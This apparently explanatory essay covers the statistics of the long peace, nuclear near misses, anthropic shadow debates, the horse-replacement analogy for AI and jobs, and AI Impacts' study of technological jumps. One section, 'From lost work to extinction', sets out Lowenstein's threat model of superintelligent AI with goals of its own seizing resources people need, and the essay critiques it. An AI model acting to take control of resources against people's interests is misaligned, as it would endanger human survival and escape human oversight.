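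He also extended the simulation into the future and found that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it became statistically unusual. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years, and said that a richer model that accounted for who was fighting and why might require fewer. Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think* quotes the 2018 paper's conclusion that the peace "may be substantially more fragile than proponents believe".

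The 62% figure is high partly because it allows the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in 181 years. Someone with an independent reason to expect a change around 1945, such as the invention of the bomb, can test that period alone. At the average rate for the whole record, we would expect 8.5 large wars between 1940 and 2003. The chance of five or fewer is about 15%, which is still not low enough to prove a change.

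But failing to prove that the rate changed doesn't show that it stayed the same. Five large wars are five to six times as probable if the rate halved in 1940 as if it stayed at its earlier level. That ratio overstates the case for a change, because anyone who proposes one now has picked its date and size after seeing the wars. Clauset says that his results rule out only a dramatic change, and that the small number of large wars makes any test weak. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since added another large war, but this doesn't settle the question, because the post-war rate would have led us to expect about two new ones by now.

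### Replies and newer work

Other methods find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used techniques designed for data with extreme values and found that the statistics of battle deaths shifted around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. These shifts are evidence against a single unchanging process. They are weaker evidence for a lasting peace, since a pattern that has changed four times in two centuries may change again. If the decades from 1910 to 1950 were exceptionally violent, the calm that followed may also be partly a return to normal.

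Whether war has declined depends partly on how it is measured. Pinker often used deaths as a share of world population, which have fallen a great deal. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. The measure also implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen less violent. The share is the right figure for an individual's risk of dying in battle, which *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) studies. The number of wars matters more for estimating the chance that a nuclear war will start.

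Clauset suggests that peace among European powers may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, two opposite trends that would not show in the world total. A nuclear war is most likely to involve states that have the weapons, so a decline in war among the great powers alone would still be important. There have been too few wars between great powers to test well whether such a decline has happened.

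### Rare and very large wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 2,000 years of wars and were more skeptical of the long peace since 1945. They found no trend in the time between the largest wars. They also calculated that the true average number of deaths per war is considerably higher than the average in the historical record.

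Suppose, for example, that 999 wars in 1,000 kill 10,000 people each and the other one kills 100 million. The true average is about 110,000 deaths per war. But a historian with a record of 95 wars has a 91% chance of having no war of the larger kind in it, and would then estimate the average at 10,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure. Cirillo and Taleb use a more elaborate method, partly because no war can kill more people than are alive. They fit a distribution with no upper limit, which makes very large values easier to analyse, and then convert the result back to the limited range.

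*The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later summary, calls the idea of a long peace statistically invalid. Cirillo went further in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), writing that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That claim is too strong for nuclear war, since eight decades without one make a risk of 5% a year very doubtful. But it is fair as a warning against inferring a low risk from the same record.

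Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his book had already made these points. Its chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the extreme range of war sizes. Much of the disagreement is about emphasis, because wars can become rarer while the worst possible war becomes worse. Nuclear weapons, which multiplied the power of a single bomb a thousandfold or more, may have had both effects. If they made great-power war one-fifth as likely but twenty times deadlier, they quadrupled the expected number of deaths, though the record so far would show only that such wars had become rarer.

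Clauset's model implies a war at least as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years, or a chance of about 0.6% a year. That is between 0.1% and 1%, and the nuclear record gives little basis for choosing between those two rates. Such a war need not be nuclear, and fear of nuclear weapons may prevent some of these wars, so the figure is only a rough guide to nuclear risk.

### Near misses

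The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show how often one nearly started. Sandberg gives several examples of what he calls a disturbingly large number of close calls. During the Cuban crisis, American ships trapped a Soviet submarine, and its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. That same week, a bear set off a false alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed interceptors almost took off. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into the American early-warning computer, which then displayed a Soviet attack. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke protocol by treating a warning of American missiles as false. In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alert that reached President Yeltsin.

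*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by an undergraduate philosophy student, describes accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1961 a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs crashed in North Carolina, and both bombs were partly armed by the time they left the aircraft. In 1980 a technician dropped a wrench in a missile silo in Arkansas. Fuel leaked and exploded, and the blast threw a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo.

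Simply counting these incidents doesn't show whether war was close or the safeguards worked. Suppose there have been twenty near misses in 81 years. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one ends in war at 1 in 22. At about one near miss every four years, the risk is 1.1% a year, almost the same as the rule gives when applied to the years without war. If there had been a hundred near misses, each would look less dangerous, but the yearly risk would barely change, at about 1.2%.

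The details of a near miss are more informative than its safe ending, just as the charred O-rings were more informative to engineers than the safe landings. How alarming a near miss is depends on whether several independent safeguards remained or luck had replaced them. In 1979 the American system had a second source of information for false alarms. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. In 1983 a good deal depended on one man's judgement, although Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm before anyone launched a missile. After the crash in North Carolina, a government engineer concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

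Near misses can also reduce later risk by prompting safeguards. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis, and engineers made weapons harder to set off by accident. Estimates of today's danger based on the incidents of the 1960s may therefore be too high, though governments may be keeping recent incidents secret.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* treats four of these incidents as each having a 50% chance of causing a nuclear catastrophe, which would have given humanity a 6.25% chance of surviving all four. Survival would usually be a reason to doubt the 50% figure. If the chance was 5% per incident, survival was 81% likely, so the fact that humanity survived is evidence for the lower figure by a factor of thirteen. The essay avoids this conclusion by supposing that there are many worlds, and that few people are alive to look back in those where a catastrophe happened.

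### The anthropic shadow

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald studied bullet holes in returning bombers and advised armouring the areas without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. An observation selection effect is a similar distortion, in which only survivors are there to examine the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this effect makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have ended human life. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no survivor could observe.

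Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would then be alive on 550 planets, and they would find a past eruption on only 50 of these, or 1 in 11. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the frequency they observe. If an eruption always killed everyone, nobody alive would ever find one in their past. The researchers concluded that history should give us "no confidence" about the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

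Sandberg extends to nuclear war an argument made mainly about natural disasters, that people can only look back on histories that left survivors. In his model, the world moves at random between levels of international tension, and at the highest level it may fall into a war that leaves no observers. People in the surviving worlds therefore see a history in which tension eased more often than it tends to in the model. Their past looks even more peaceful when the model is made deadlier.

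Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors of a dangerous world will tend to see few disasters, but denies that they should therefore raise their estimate of the risk. Thomas argues that their survival is also evidence that the world is not very dangerous, and that the two effects cancel out.

We can check this with the volcano example. Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

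- If it is 1 in 2, only 0.14% of planets still have people after eleven periods. If it is 1 in 11, 39% do. Survival favours 1 in 11 by about 280 to 1.
- Among planets that still have people, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1 in 2, because survivors in the safer case have usually seen none.
- Together these favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, which is the frequency the record shows.

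A calculation that starts with the survivors and uses only their records includes the factor of four but omits the factor of 280. Thomas compares this to judging a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

The same reasoning applies to a nuclear war that would kill everyone. If there were 1,000 worlds with a risk of 1% a year and 1,000 with a risk of 0.1%, about 443 of the first group and 922 of the second would still have people after 81 years. None of these surviving worlds would have had such a war, but a person in one of them would have a 32% chance of being in the higher-risk group, the same figure we reached earlier without considering selection.

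Thomas uses two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, to answer the obvious objection that this person could not have observed anything else. Jill would be alive whatever happened on Earth, so she can clearly treat the absence of fatal eruptions there as evidence that they are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that she does. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how common eruptions are, so Jack can draw the same conclusion.

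Toby Crisford makes a related point in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) by imagining a planet where catastrophes tend to change the colour of the sky. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But once they have counted their past catastrophes, they learn nothing more about the risk from seeing a blue sky. Crisford argues that they likewise learn nothing more from being alive.

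Thomas's argument rests on the disputed principle that people should match their expectations to the known chances, without first adjusting for how many observers each outcome would produce. Some philosophers instead start with a person who does not yet know who they are, so the number of people in each possible world can affect the answer. Still, the claim that survival provides no evidence about the risk needs a theory to support it, because the fact that nobody could have observed their own extinction is not enough.

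### Wars that leave survivors

Most nuclear wars would probably not kill everyone. Sandberg thinks that the selection effect would persist as long as survivors were few, and *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* gives a formula for it. If a share X of worlds has had a war, and the average population is A in those worlds and B in the others, the share of people with a war in their past is

AX/(AX + B(1 − X))

Suppose half of all worlds have had a nuclear war. If each war killed 95% of people, about 5% of those now alive across all worlds would have a war in their past. If each killed half, the share would be a third, and if each killed a tenth, it would be 47%. The deaths push the share far below half only when wars kill nearly everyone.

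The essay's own estimates weaken its conclusion. It supposes a 95% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would occur by 2020 and kill 95% of people. By the formula, 49% of people alive afterwards would be living in a world that had suffered one. Even if we accept everything else in the essay, finding ourselves among the other 51% is mild evidence that the risk was lower, favouring a negligible risk over a 95% risk by about two to one. Thomas's approach raises this to twenty to one, because it compares a 5% chance of avoiding war with a near certainty of avoiding it.

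Smaller events offer a test that selection can hardly distort, because an accidental explosion at an air base, a single bomb used on a battlefield or a limited exchange between two countries would have left most of humanity alive to record it. A contributor to *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, argues that if the near misses had been that near, there should be many possible histories in which part of the world was destroyed and the rest carried on, and we should not be surprised to find ourselves in one. No such explosion has happened since 1945, which suggests that some of the famous close calls were less close than they sound, unless almost any use of a nuclear weapon would have escalated until hardly anyone was left.

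## Horses and engines: an analogy for sudden replacement

Nobody yet knows how the safe record of nuclear weapons will end, but the history of the working horse is complete. Engines improved for two centuries while the number of horses grew, and then American farmers gave up nearly all their horses within about forty years. In *Horses*, a five-minute talk published in December 2025, Andy Jones uses this history to suggest what AI may do to people's work.

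Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. By his account, engineers invented steam engines in 1700 and made them 20% better every decade for 200 years. The first 120 years of improvement had no effect on horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, the number of horses in the United States fell by 90%. He sees the same pattern in chess, where computers gained 50 rating points a year for forty years. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000, but would have lost 90% ten years later.

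His last example is his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, he was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. He estimates that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does. He argues that in each case progress was steady but the machine overtook its rival suddenly.

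### How a steady fall in cost leads to a sudden switch

A farmer will usually choose the cheaper way to plough a field. If an engine costs eight times as much as a horse for the same work, halving its cost will persuade few farmers to switch, because it still costs four times as much. After two more halvings it costs the same as the horse, and many farmers will switch after even a small further improvement.

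Users differ, so they do not all switch on the same day. A simple formula for the engine's share of the market is

1/(1 + (c/h)ᵏ)

Here c is the cost of doing a job by engine, h is the cost of doing it by horse, and k is higher when users are more alike. Suppose c starts at eight times h and falls by 10% every year, and k is 8. A tenth of users will then choose the engine when it costs 32% more than a horse, perhaps because it is faster, and another tenth will keep using horses until the engine is 24% cheaper.

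| Year | Cost by engine (horse = 100) | Engine's share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | almost none |
| 10 | 279 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 165 | 2% |
| 17 | 133 | 9% |
| 20 | 97 | 56% |
| 23 | 71 | 94% |
| 30 | 34 | over 99.9% |

The engine takes fifteen years to win its first 2% of the market, but goes from 10% to 90% in about five. If farms vary so much in size and soil that k is only 2, going from 10% to 90% takes 21 years. The engine then reaches 10% after only nine years, so horse breeders get an earlier warning.

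At the rate Jones gives, 20% a decade, engines would improve by 44% in twenty years. For that improvement alone to take them from 10% to 90% of the market, four farms in five would have to switch while the engine's cost fell from 20% above the horse's to 17% below it. American farms differed too much for that. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that many Southern farmers still used mules in the 1950s, because labour was cheap there and a small plot of cotton or tobacco didn't earn enough to cover the cost of a tractor. Steady improvement at that rate can't explain a switch as fast as the one Jones describes.

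Chess ratings follow a similar curve. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 382 rating points, and a score of 10% means trailing by the same amount. For the grandmaster's expected score to fall from 90% to 10%, computers therefore had to gain about 763 points, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. In 10 years they would have gained 500 points, leaving the grandmaster with an expected score of about 34%. His starting point is also doubtful for the best machines, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Even so, 15 years is fairly short compared with the 40 years of progress he describes.

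### What the censuses counted

The horse figures need a larger correction. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table of census results, gives these totals for American farms.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1900 | 21.6 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 3.0 |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by 60%, not 90%. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by 88%. Farms lost about 490,000 to 630,000 animals a year in every decade of that period, so on a graph the decline looks more like a straight slope than a cliff. The percentage rate of decline did rise, because similar yearly losses came out of a shrinking total. Csorba's figures imply a rate of about 3% a year from 1920 to 1940, 6% a year in the 1940s and 10% a year from 1950 to 1958.

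Cities changed faster. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) cites estimates that the number of horses off farms fell 89%, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The later figure is uncertain, because a mid-1920s report in *Time* allowed for 1.8 million horses in cities. Still, an International Monetary Fund economist quoted in CleanTechnica's *The EV Transition Could Mirror The Horse To Model T Transition* (2017) estimated that cars replaced horses as the main means of transport in only 10 to 15 years.

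The long rise before 1920 was partly due to population growth. The country had about six times as many people in 1920 as in 1840, and roughly one farm horse or mule for every four people at both dates. Steam engines also made horses more useful. Trains replaced them on long journeys, but people and goods still had to get to and from the station, and there were far more of both. Roots of Progress (2024) quotes an agricultural census of 1860 on how railways increased the number and value of horses. According to Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, some people had predicted that canals, railways or even bicycles would make horses obsolete. Machines could replace horses, but less easily than these people expected.

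### Why horses lost, and who could have known

Early petrol tractors were enormous and could not work between rows of growing crops. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the first general-purpose tractor that could do this appeared in 1924. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* reports that Henry Ford cut the price of his Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, show that the price of tractors, adjusted for quality, fell steeply until the mid-1920s and then changed little. But horses needed more labour than tractors, and farm wages halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri conclude that farmers took up tractors faster after 1940 largely because higher wages had made horses unprofitable. Tractors therefore became cheaper to use than horses partly because the cost of using horses rose,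 and a forecaster who watched only engines would have missed this.

Farmers also changed what they bought faster than what they owned. A farmer with healthy horses had to compare only their running costs with the full cost of a tractor, so it could make sense to keep the horses for years but not buy new ones. Olmstead and Rhode therefore argue that the switch was much faster than the long coexistence of horses and tractors suggests. By 1954 farms had about 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026).

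The number of young animals gave an earlier warning of the decline than the total. The US Department of Agriculture's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* lists 1.73 million yearling horses in 1910, 1.33 million in 1920 and 0.49 million in 1930. In 1920 farms had almost as many horses as in 1910, but nearly a quarter fewer yearlings. The number of farm horses and mules had peaked in 1918, 206 years after Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine. Applying Laplace's rule to those 206 years alone would have given a 1 in 208 chance of a lasting decline starting in the next year, but anyone who looked at breeding had reason to put the chance much higher. In the mid-1920s Time reported that the department was advising farmers to breed more mares, so it seems to have mistaken the decline for a shortage.

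Output per horse was another misleading statistic. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, considered dividing a constant harvest by the falling number of horses. The horses' "productivity" appears to rise just as tractors are replacing them. Rising output per worker could similarly give people false comfort about their own jobs.

### Centuries or decades

In the Roots of Progress essay *Big tech transitions are slow*, Jason Crawford draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He writes that an astute observer of Newcomen's engine in 1712 could have predicted that engines would replace horses, but would have been surprised to find farmers still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumps but not wheels. It burned so much coal that it paid only where coal was cheap, and it was far too heavy to move itself.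 Engineers took about a hundred years to put engines into ships and locomotives. Steam engines never became light enough for most farm work, and tractors spread only after the invention of the internal combustion engine.

Crawford measures from the invention to the end of horse use, while Jones measures only the decline, so both can be right. But the internal combustion engine is a problem for the claim of steady progress, because it was a different machine from the steam engine. Someone in 1850 who knew exactly how fast steam engines were improving could not have worked out when horses would disappear from farms.

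By analogy, Crawford expects AI's effects to take decades. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings to benefit. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. But several obstacles to early engines, such as weight and dirty fuel, have no close counterpart in software that people can use on computers they already own. The gaps Crawford saw in AI in 2024, including limited memory and ability to plan, narrowed within two years.

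The questions at Anthropic are an example of how fast software can take over a task, but they are weak evidence about the economy. Jones compares the six months it took to replace him with the decades it took to replace horses, but the first figure is for one task at one company and the second is for a whole country. A single farm could also have replaced its horses within a few months of buying a tractor. Anthropic's staff were unusually likely to use Claude, since they make it.

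He also gives no measure of steady progress for AI like the ones he gives for engines and chess. He says that spending on AI data centres has been growing steadily; it had reached 2% of US GDP a year and was doubling. But spending measures investment rather than how well the models work. Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a conference site's page about the talk, describes his chart as showing a gradual decline in human answers while AI answers rose sharply.

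If people still answered 20% of the original 4,000 questions a month, or about 800, then they and Claude together answered about 30,800, almost eight times as many as before. Most of Claude's 30,000 answers were therefore to additional questions, some of which new staff might never have asked a busy colleague. Railways also increased demand, but that growth created work for horses, whereas Claude answered all of the additional questions and most of the original ones.

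### What makes an analogy good evidence

An argument by analogy infers that what held in one case, the source, will hold in another, the target, because the two are alike. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis like the Earth, and several have moons. Reid had no evidence that moons make life more likely, so finding another planet with a moon would not have strengthened his argument.

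In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for analogies in science. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature the argument carries over to the target. The target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists used to reason about heat as if it were a fluid. By Hesse's standard, this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

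Paul Bartha proposed a more flexible test in 2010. Someone arguing from analogy should first spell out the connection in the source, then check whether the target is known to lack anything that connection depends on. Which differences are critical therefore depends on the conclusion. For example, a horse's inability to own land matters a great deal when predicting what will happen to the horse, but not when predicting whether a farmer will buy a tractor.

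The comparison with horses is a good reason to take the possibility of sudden replacement seriously. Economists call the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do the "lump of labour fallacy". In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s citing a similar fallacy to dismiss fears about horses, which had survived every new machine so far. The horses' later decline shows that surviving earlier machines does not guarantee surviving the next one, though it does not show how likely people are to lose their work.

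### Where people differ from horses

Buyers switched from horses to engines because they wanted ploughing or transport and did not much care what provided it. The same is true of much of the work people are paid for, including answering technical questions. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people also pay for human company and attention, as when they go to a favourite bar or hire a coach. A cheaper machine would not fully replace the people who provide those services, although there may not be enough such jobs for everyone.

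People can also change tasks. Horses could too, up to a point, and they made more short journeys when trains took over the long ones. Changing tasks stopped working for horses in the twentieth century because, as the Hoover Institution's Lowenstein puts it, technology could do almost anything a horse could do, and do it better. People have a much wider range of skills and can learn new ones. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* observes that whenever machines have reduced the value of human muscles or fingers, something else has more than made up for it. This is another long record without a catastrophe, and it depends on there being other work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. People would still have such work if a machine could do only some human jobs, but they might not if it could learn nearly all of them.

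Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought in 2015 that machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade, and they were right. They did not rule out that this would happen later. If it did, they argued, other differences between people and horses would become critical. Unlike horses, people own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, many can vote, and they can revolt.

These differences affect whether replacing people would be a catastrophe, though they do not prevent employers from doing it. Alaska, for instance, pays each resident a yearly share of its oil income ($1,884 in 2014), and a government could do something similar with the profits from machines. Someone who lost a job but received a comfortable income might be better off. Without such a policy, ownership would help only people who own something. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding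 that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. How well votes would protect these people depends on whether governments would keep listening to them once their work was worth little.

The word "disappeared" also suggests something worse than unemployment. Farmers bred horses mainly for work, so when they needed fewer they bred fewer, and later they sent many to slaughter. Csorba reports that of the horses and mules that left farms, federally inspected plants turned 6% into animal food in 1940 and 49% in 1956. People don't have children chiefly to supply employers with labour, and a fall in demand for human labour would not by itself lead anyone to kill people. The comparison with horses can therefore support a forecast of unemployment without implying that people would die.

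### From lost work to extinction

Lowenstein's paper for the Hoover Institution extends the analogy to human extinction. People take the place of the horses, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task) takes the place of the people. Demand for horses grew for thousands of years as human technology improved, then collapsed when technology could replace them. Lowenstein argues that AI might likewise benefit people at first and later have no use for them.

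Economists often doubt this because of the theory of comparative advantage, associated with David Ricardo, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Lowenstein replies that trade would probably not save people, because keeping them alive would use resources that AI could use for other purposes. Farm horses show how this could happen. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature horse needed the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Suppose those acres could grow $90 worth of food for people each year, and the horse's work is worth $70. The owner loses $20 a year by keeping the horse, although it still does useful work. The cropland that fed American horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

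The owner in this example controls both the land and the horse. People now own the land that feeds them, so the same calculation would threaten their survival only if AI systems controlled land or other resources that people need and did not care enough about people to leave them a share. Lowenstein assumes that AI would have goals of its own. Whether it would, and whether it could take control of those resources, are critical points in Bartha's sense. The history of horses can't settle either question because horses never controlled the land, so it gives little support to Lowenstein's conclusion that sufficiently powerful AI would be "very, very likely deadly".

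Lowenstein notes that Americans were fond of horses but still did not keep most of them. They did keep some, and the number later grew. Olmstead and Rhode cite a survey that counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States in 1999, about a fifth of the 1918 peak on farms. If AI controlled the world's resources and valued people about as much as Americans value horses, humanity might survive, but losing a similar share of the population would still be a catastrophe.

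## How often measured progress jumps: technology records and AI tests

The decline of the working horse is one case, and people remember it because it seems sudden. To judge how likely AI is to improve abruptly, it would help to know how often technologies in general do so. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for discontinuities, which are jumps well beyond what a measure's earlier course would predict. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

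### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers expressed each jump as the number of years by which it ran ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the jump is 95 years. In general,

jump = (new record − old record)/(earlier gain per year) − years since the old record

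For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, the same formula works with the logarithms of the records. The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They also judged, case by case, whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to clearly depart from it.

| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large and clear jumps |
|---|---|---|
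| Number found | 88 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 (53%) | 12 (32%) |

Ten events produced the large, clear jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year.

AI Impacts describes the 32% as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, because it chose these trends on the grounds that they might contain jumps, partly by asking the public for suggestions. Even some famous breakthroughs caused no jump of ten years or more. Penicillin caused none in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the program that made neural networks popular in 2012, caused none in the error rate of image recognition, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare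 it with. They also followed some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps and the 32% could be too low.

The yearly rate of 0.1% is also shaky. It is an average of the separate rates for each trend. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, but that figure depends heavily on how many ancient centuries with poor records are included. If 0.1% is roughly right, a given measure has about a 1% chance of jumping in the next decade. Among a hundred independent measures, the chance of at least one jump in that time is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). So a jump in some measure of AI would not be very surprising, unless that measure had been chosen in advance.

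The number of years assigned to a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data, so a researcher with enough freedom to choose the curve afterwards can make many jumps disappear. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, that was a jump of about 400 years. But the sizes of British warships also fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and becomes infinite at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola was still a poor forecast, because it implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

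Large jumps occurred in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends in something closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. Six trends is a small sample, but one plausible reason for the difference is that a builder can push one feature far ahead by sacrificing the others. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload.

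### Flying across the Atlantic

Some jumps come from steady progress in a different technology. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots, around four times as fast as the quickest liner. At the earlier rate of improvement, reaching that speed would have taken another 351 years.

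*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how a smooth trend in airspeed produced an abrupt jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which was the record average speed of a liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Designers improved both speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed did not affect the transatlantic record until aeroplanes could fly far enough to cross, when all the gains appeared at once.

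The longer the threshold delays the new technology, the larger the jump. Planes would have beaten the liners by less if they had gained enough range in 1910, and by more if they had gained it in 1930.

Missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. In this case a forecaster could have worked out the minimum size of the jump from school physics. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so the distance it covers depends on how fast it is going when the engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v has a range R of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, and therefore

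speed over the ground = √(gR/2)

For a range of 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots, the figure Grace gives for the shortest crossing. A ballistic missile launched at that angle could not cross the ocean slowly, so the first one able to cross was bound to break the record by a very large margin, as long as it was developed before aircraft of similar speed. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump of about 500 years.

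The same formula gives a speed of about 2,400 knots for a range of 200 miles, roughly the range of the German V-2 rocket of 1944. In 1945, the fastest aircraft that could carry a military load across the Atlantic flew at 288 knots. Rockets were therefore already several times faster than planes 13 years before the transatlantic record reflected this. Increasing the range eightfold required only √8, or about 2.8, times the ground speed.

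A chart of past crossing speeds would not have helped predict either jump. Someone who also charted the range of planes or rockets could have seen the jump coming and perhaps estimated its date, just as the falling cost of engines could help someone estimate when farmers would give up horses. But they had to know which second quantity mattered and where its threshold lay. Both were obvious for the Atlantic, because a plane or rocket needed enough range to cross the ocean.

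### New physics, and a smooth record in chess

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a jump that no earlier trend indicated. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives per kilogram from around half that of TNT to around twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT.

AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. With only the round figures above, exponential growth gives about 5,600 years and a straight line about three million, so the number should not be taken literally. Extrapolating any of these curves would not have predicted the bomb. Earlier explosives released chemical energy, while the bomb released nuclear energy, which is millions of times greater for the same weight of fuel. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in late 1938. A well-informed person could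 then have predicted a huge jump from the physics, but less than seven years before it happened.

Grace lists three other features that may have contributed to the jump. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which is another threshold. The bomb project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. And scientists understood the possibility so late that it was worth a massive effort almost as soon as they knew of it. The jump was confined to power per unit of weight. The evidence on destruction per dollar, though weak, shows no clear advance.

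Scientific theory can also mislead forecasters about jumps. From 1957 physicists had a successful theory of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and they took it to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. In several of these cases, the jump began a lasting, faster trend.

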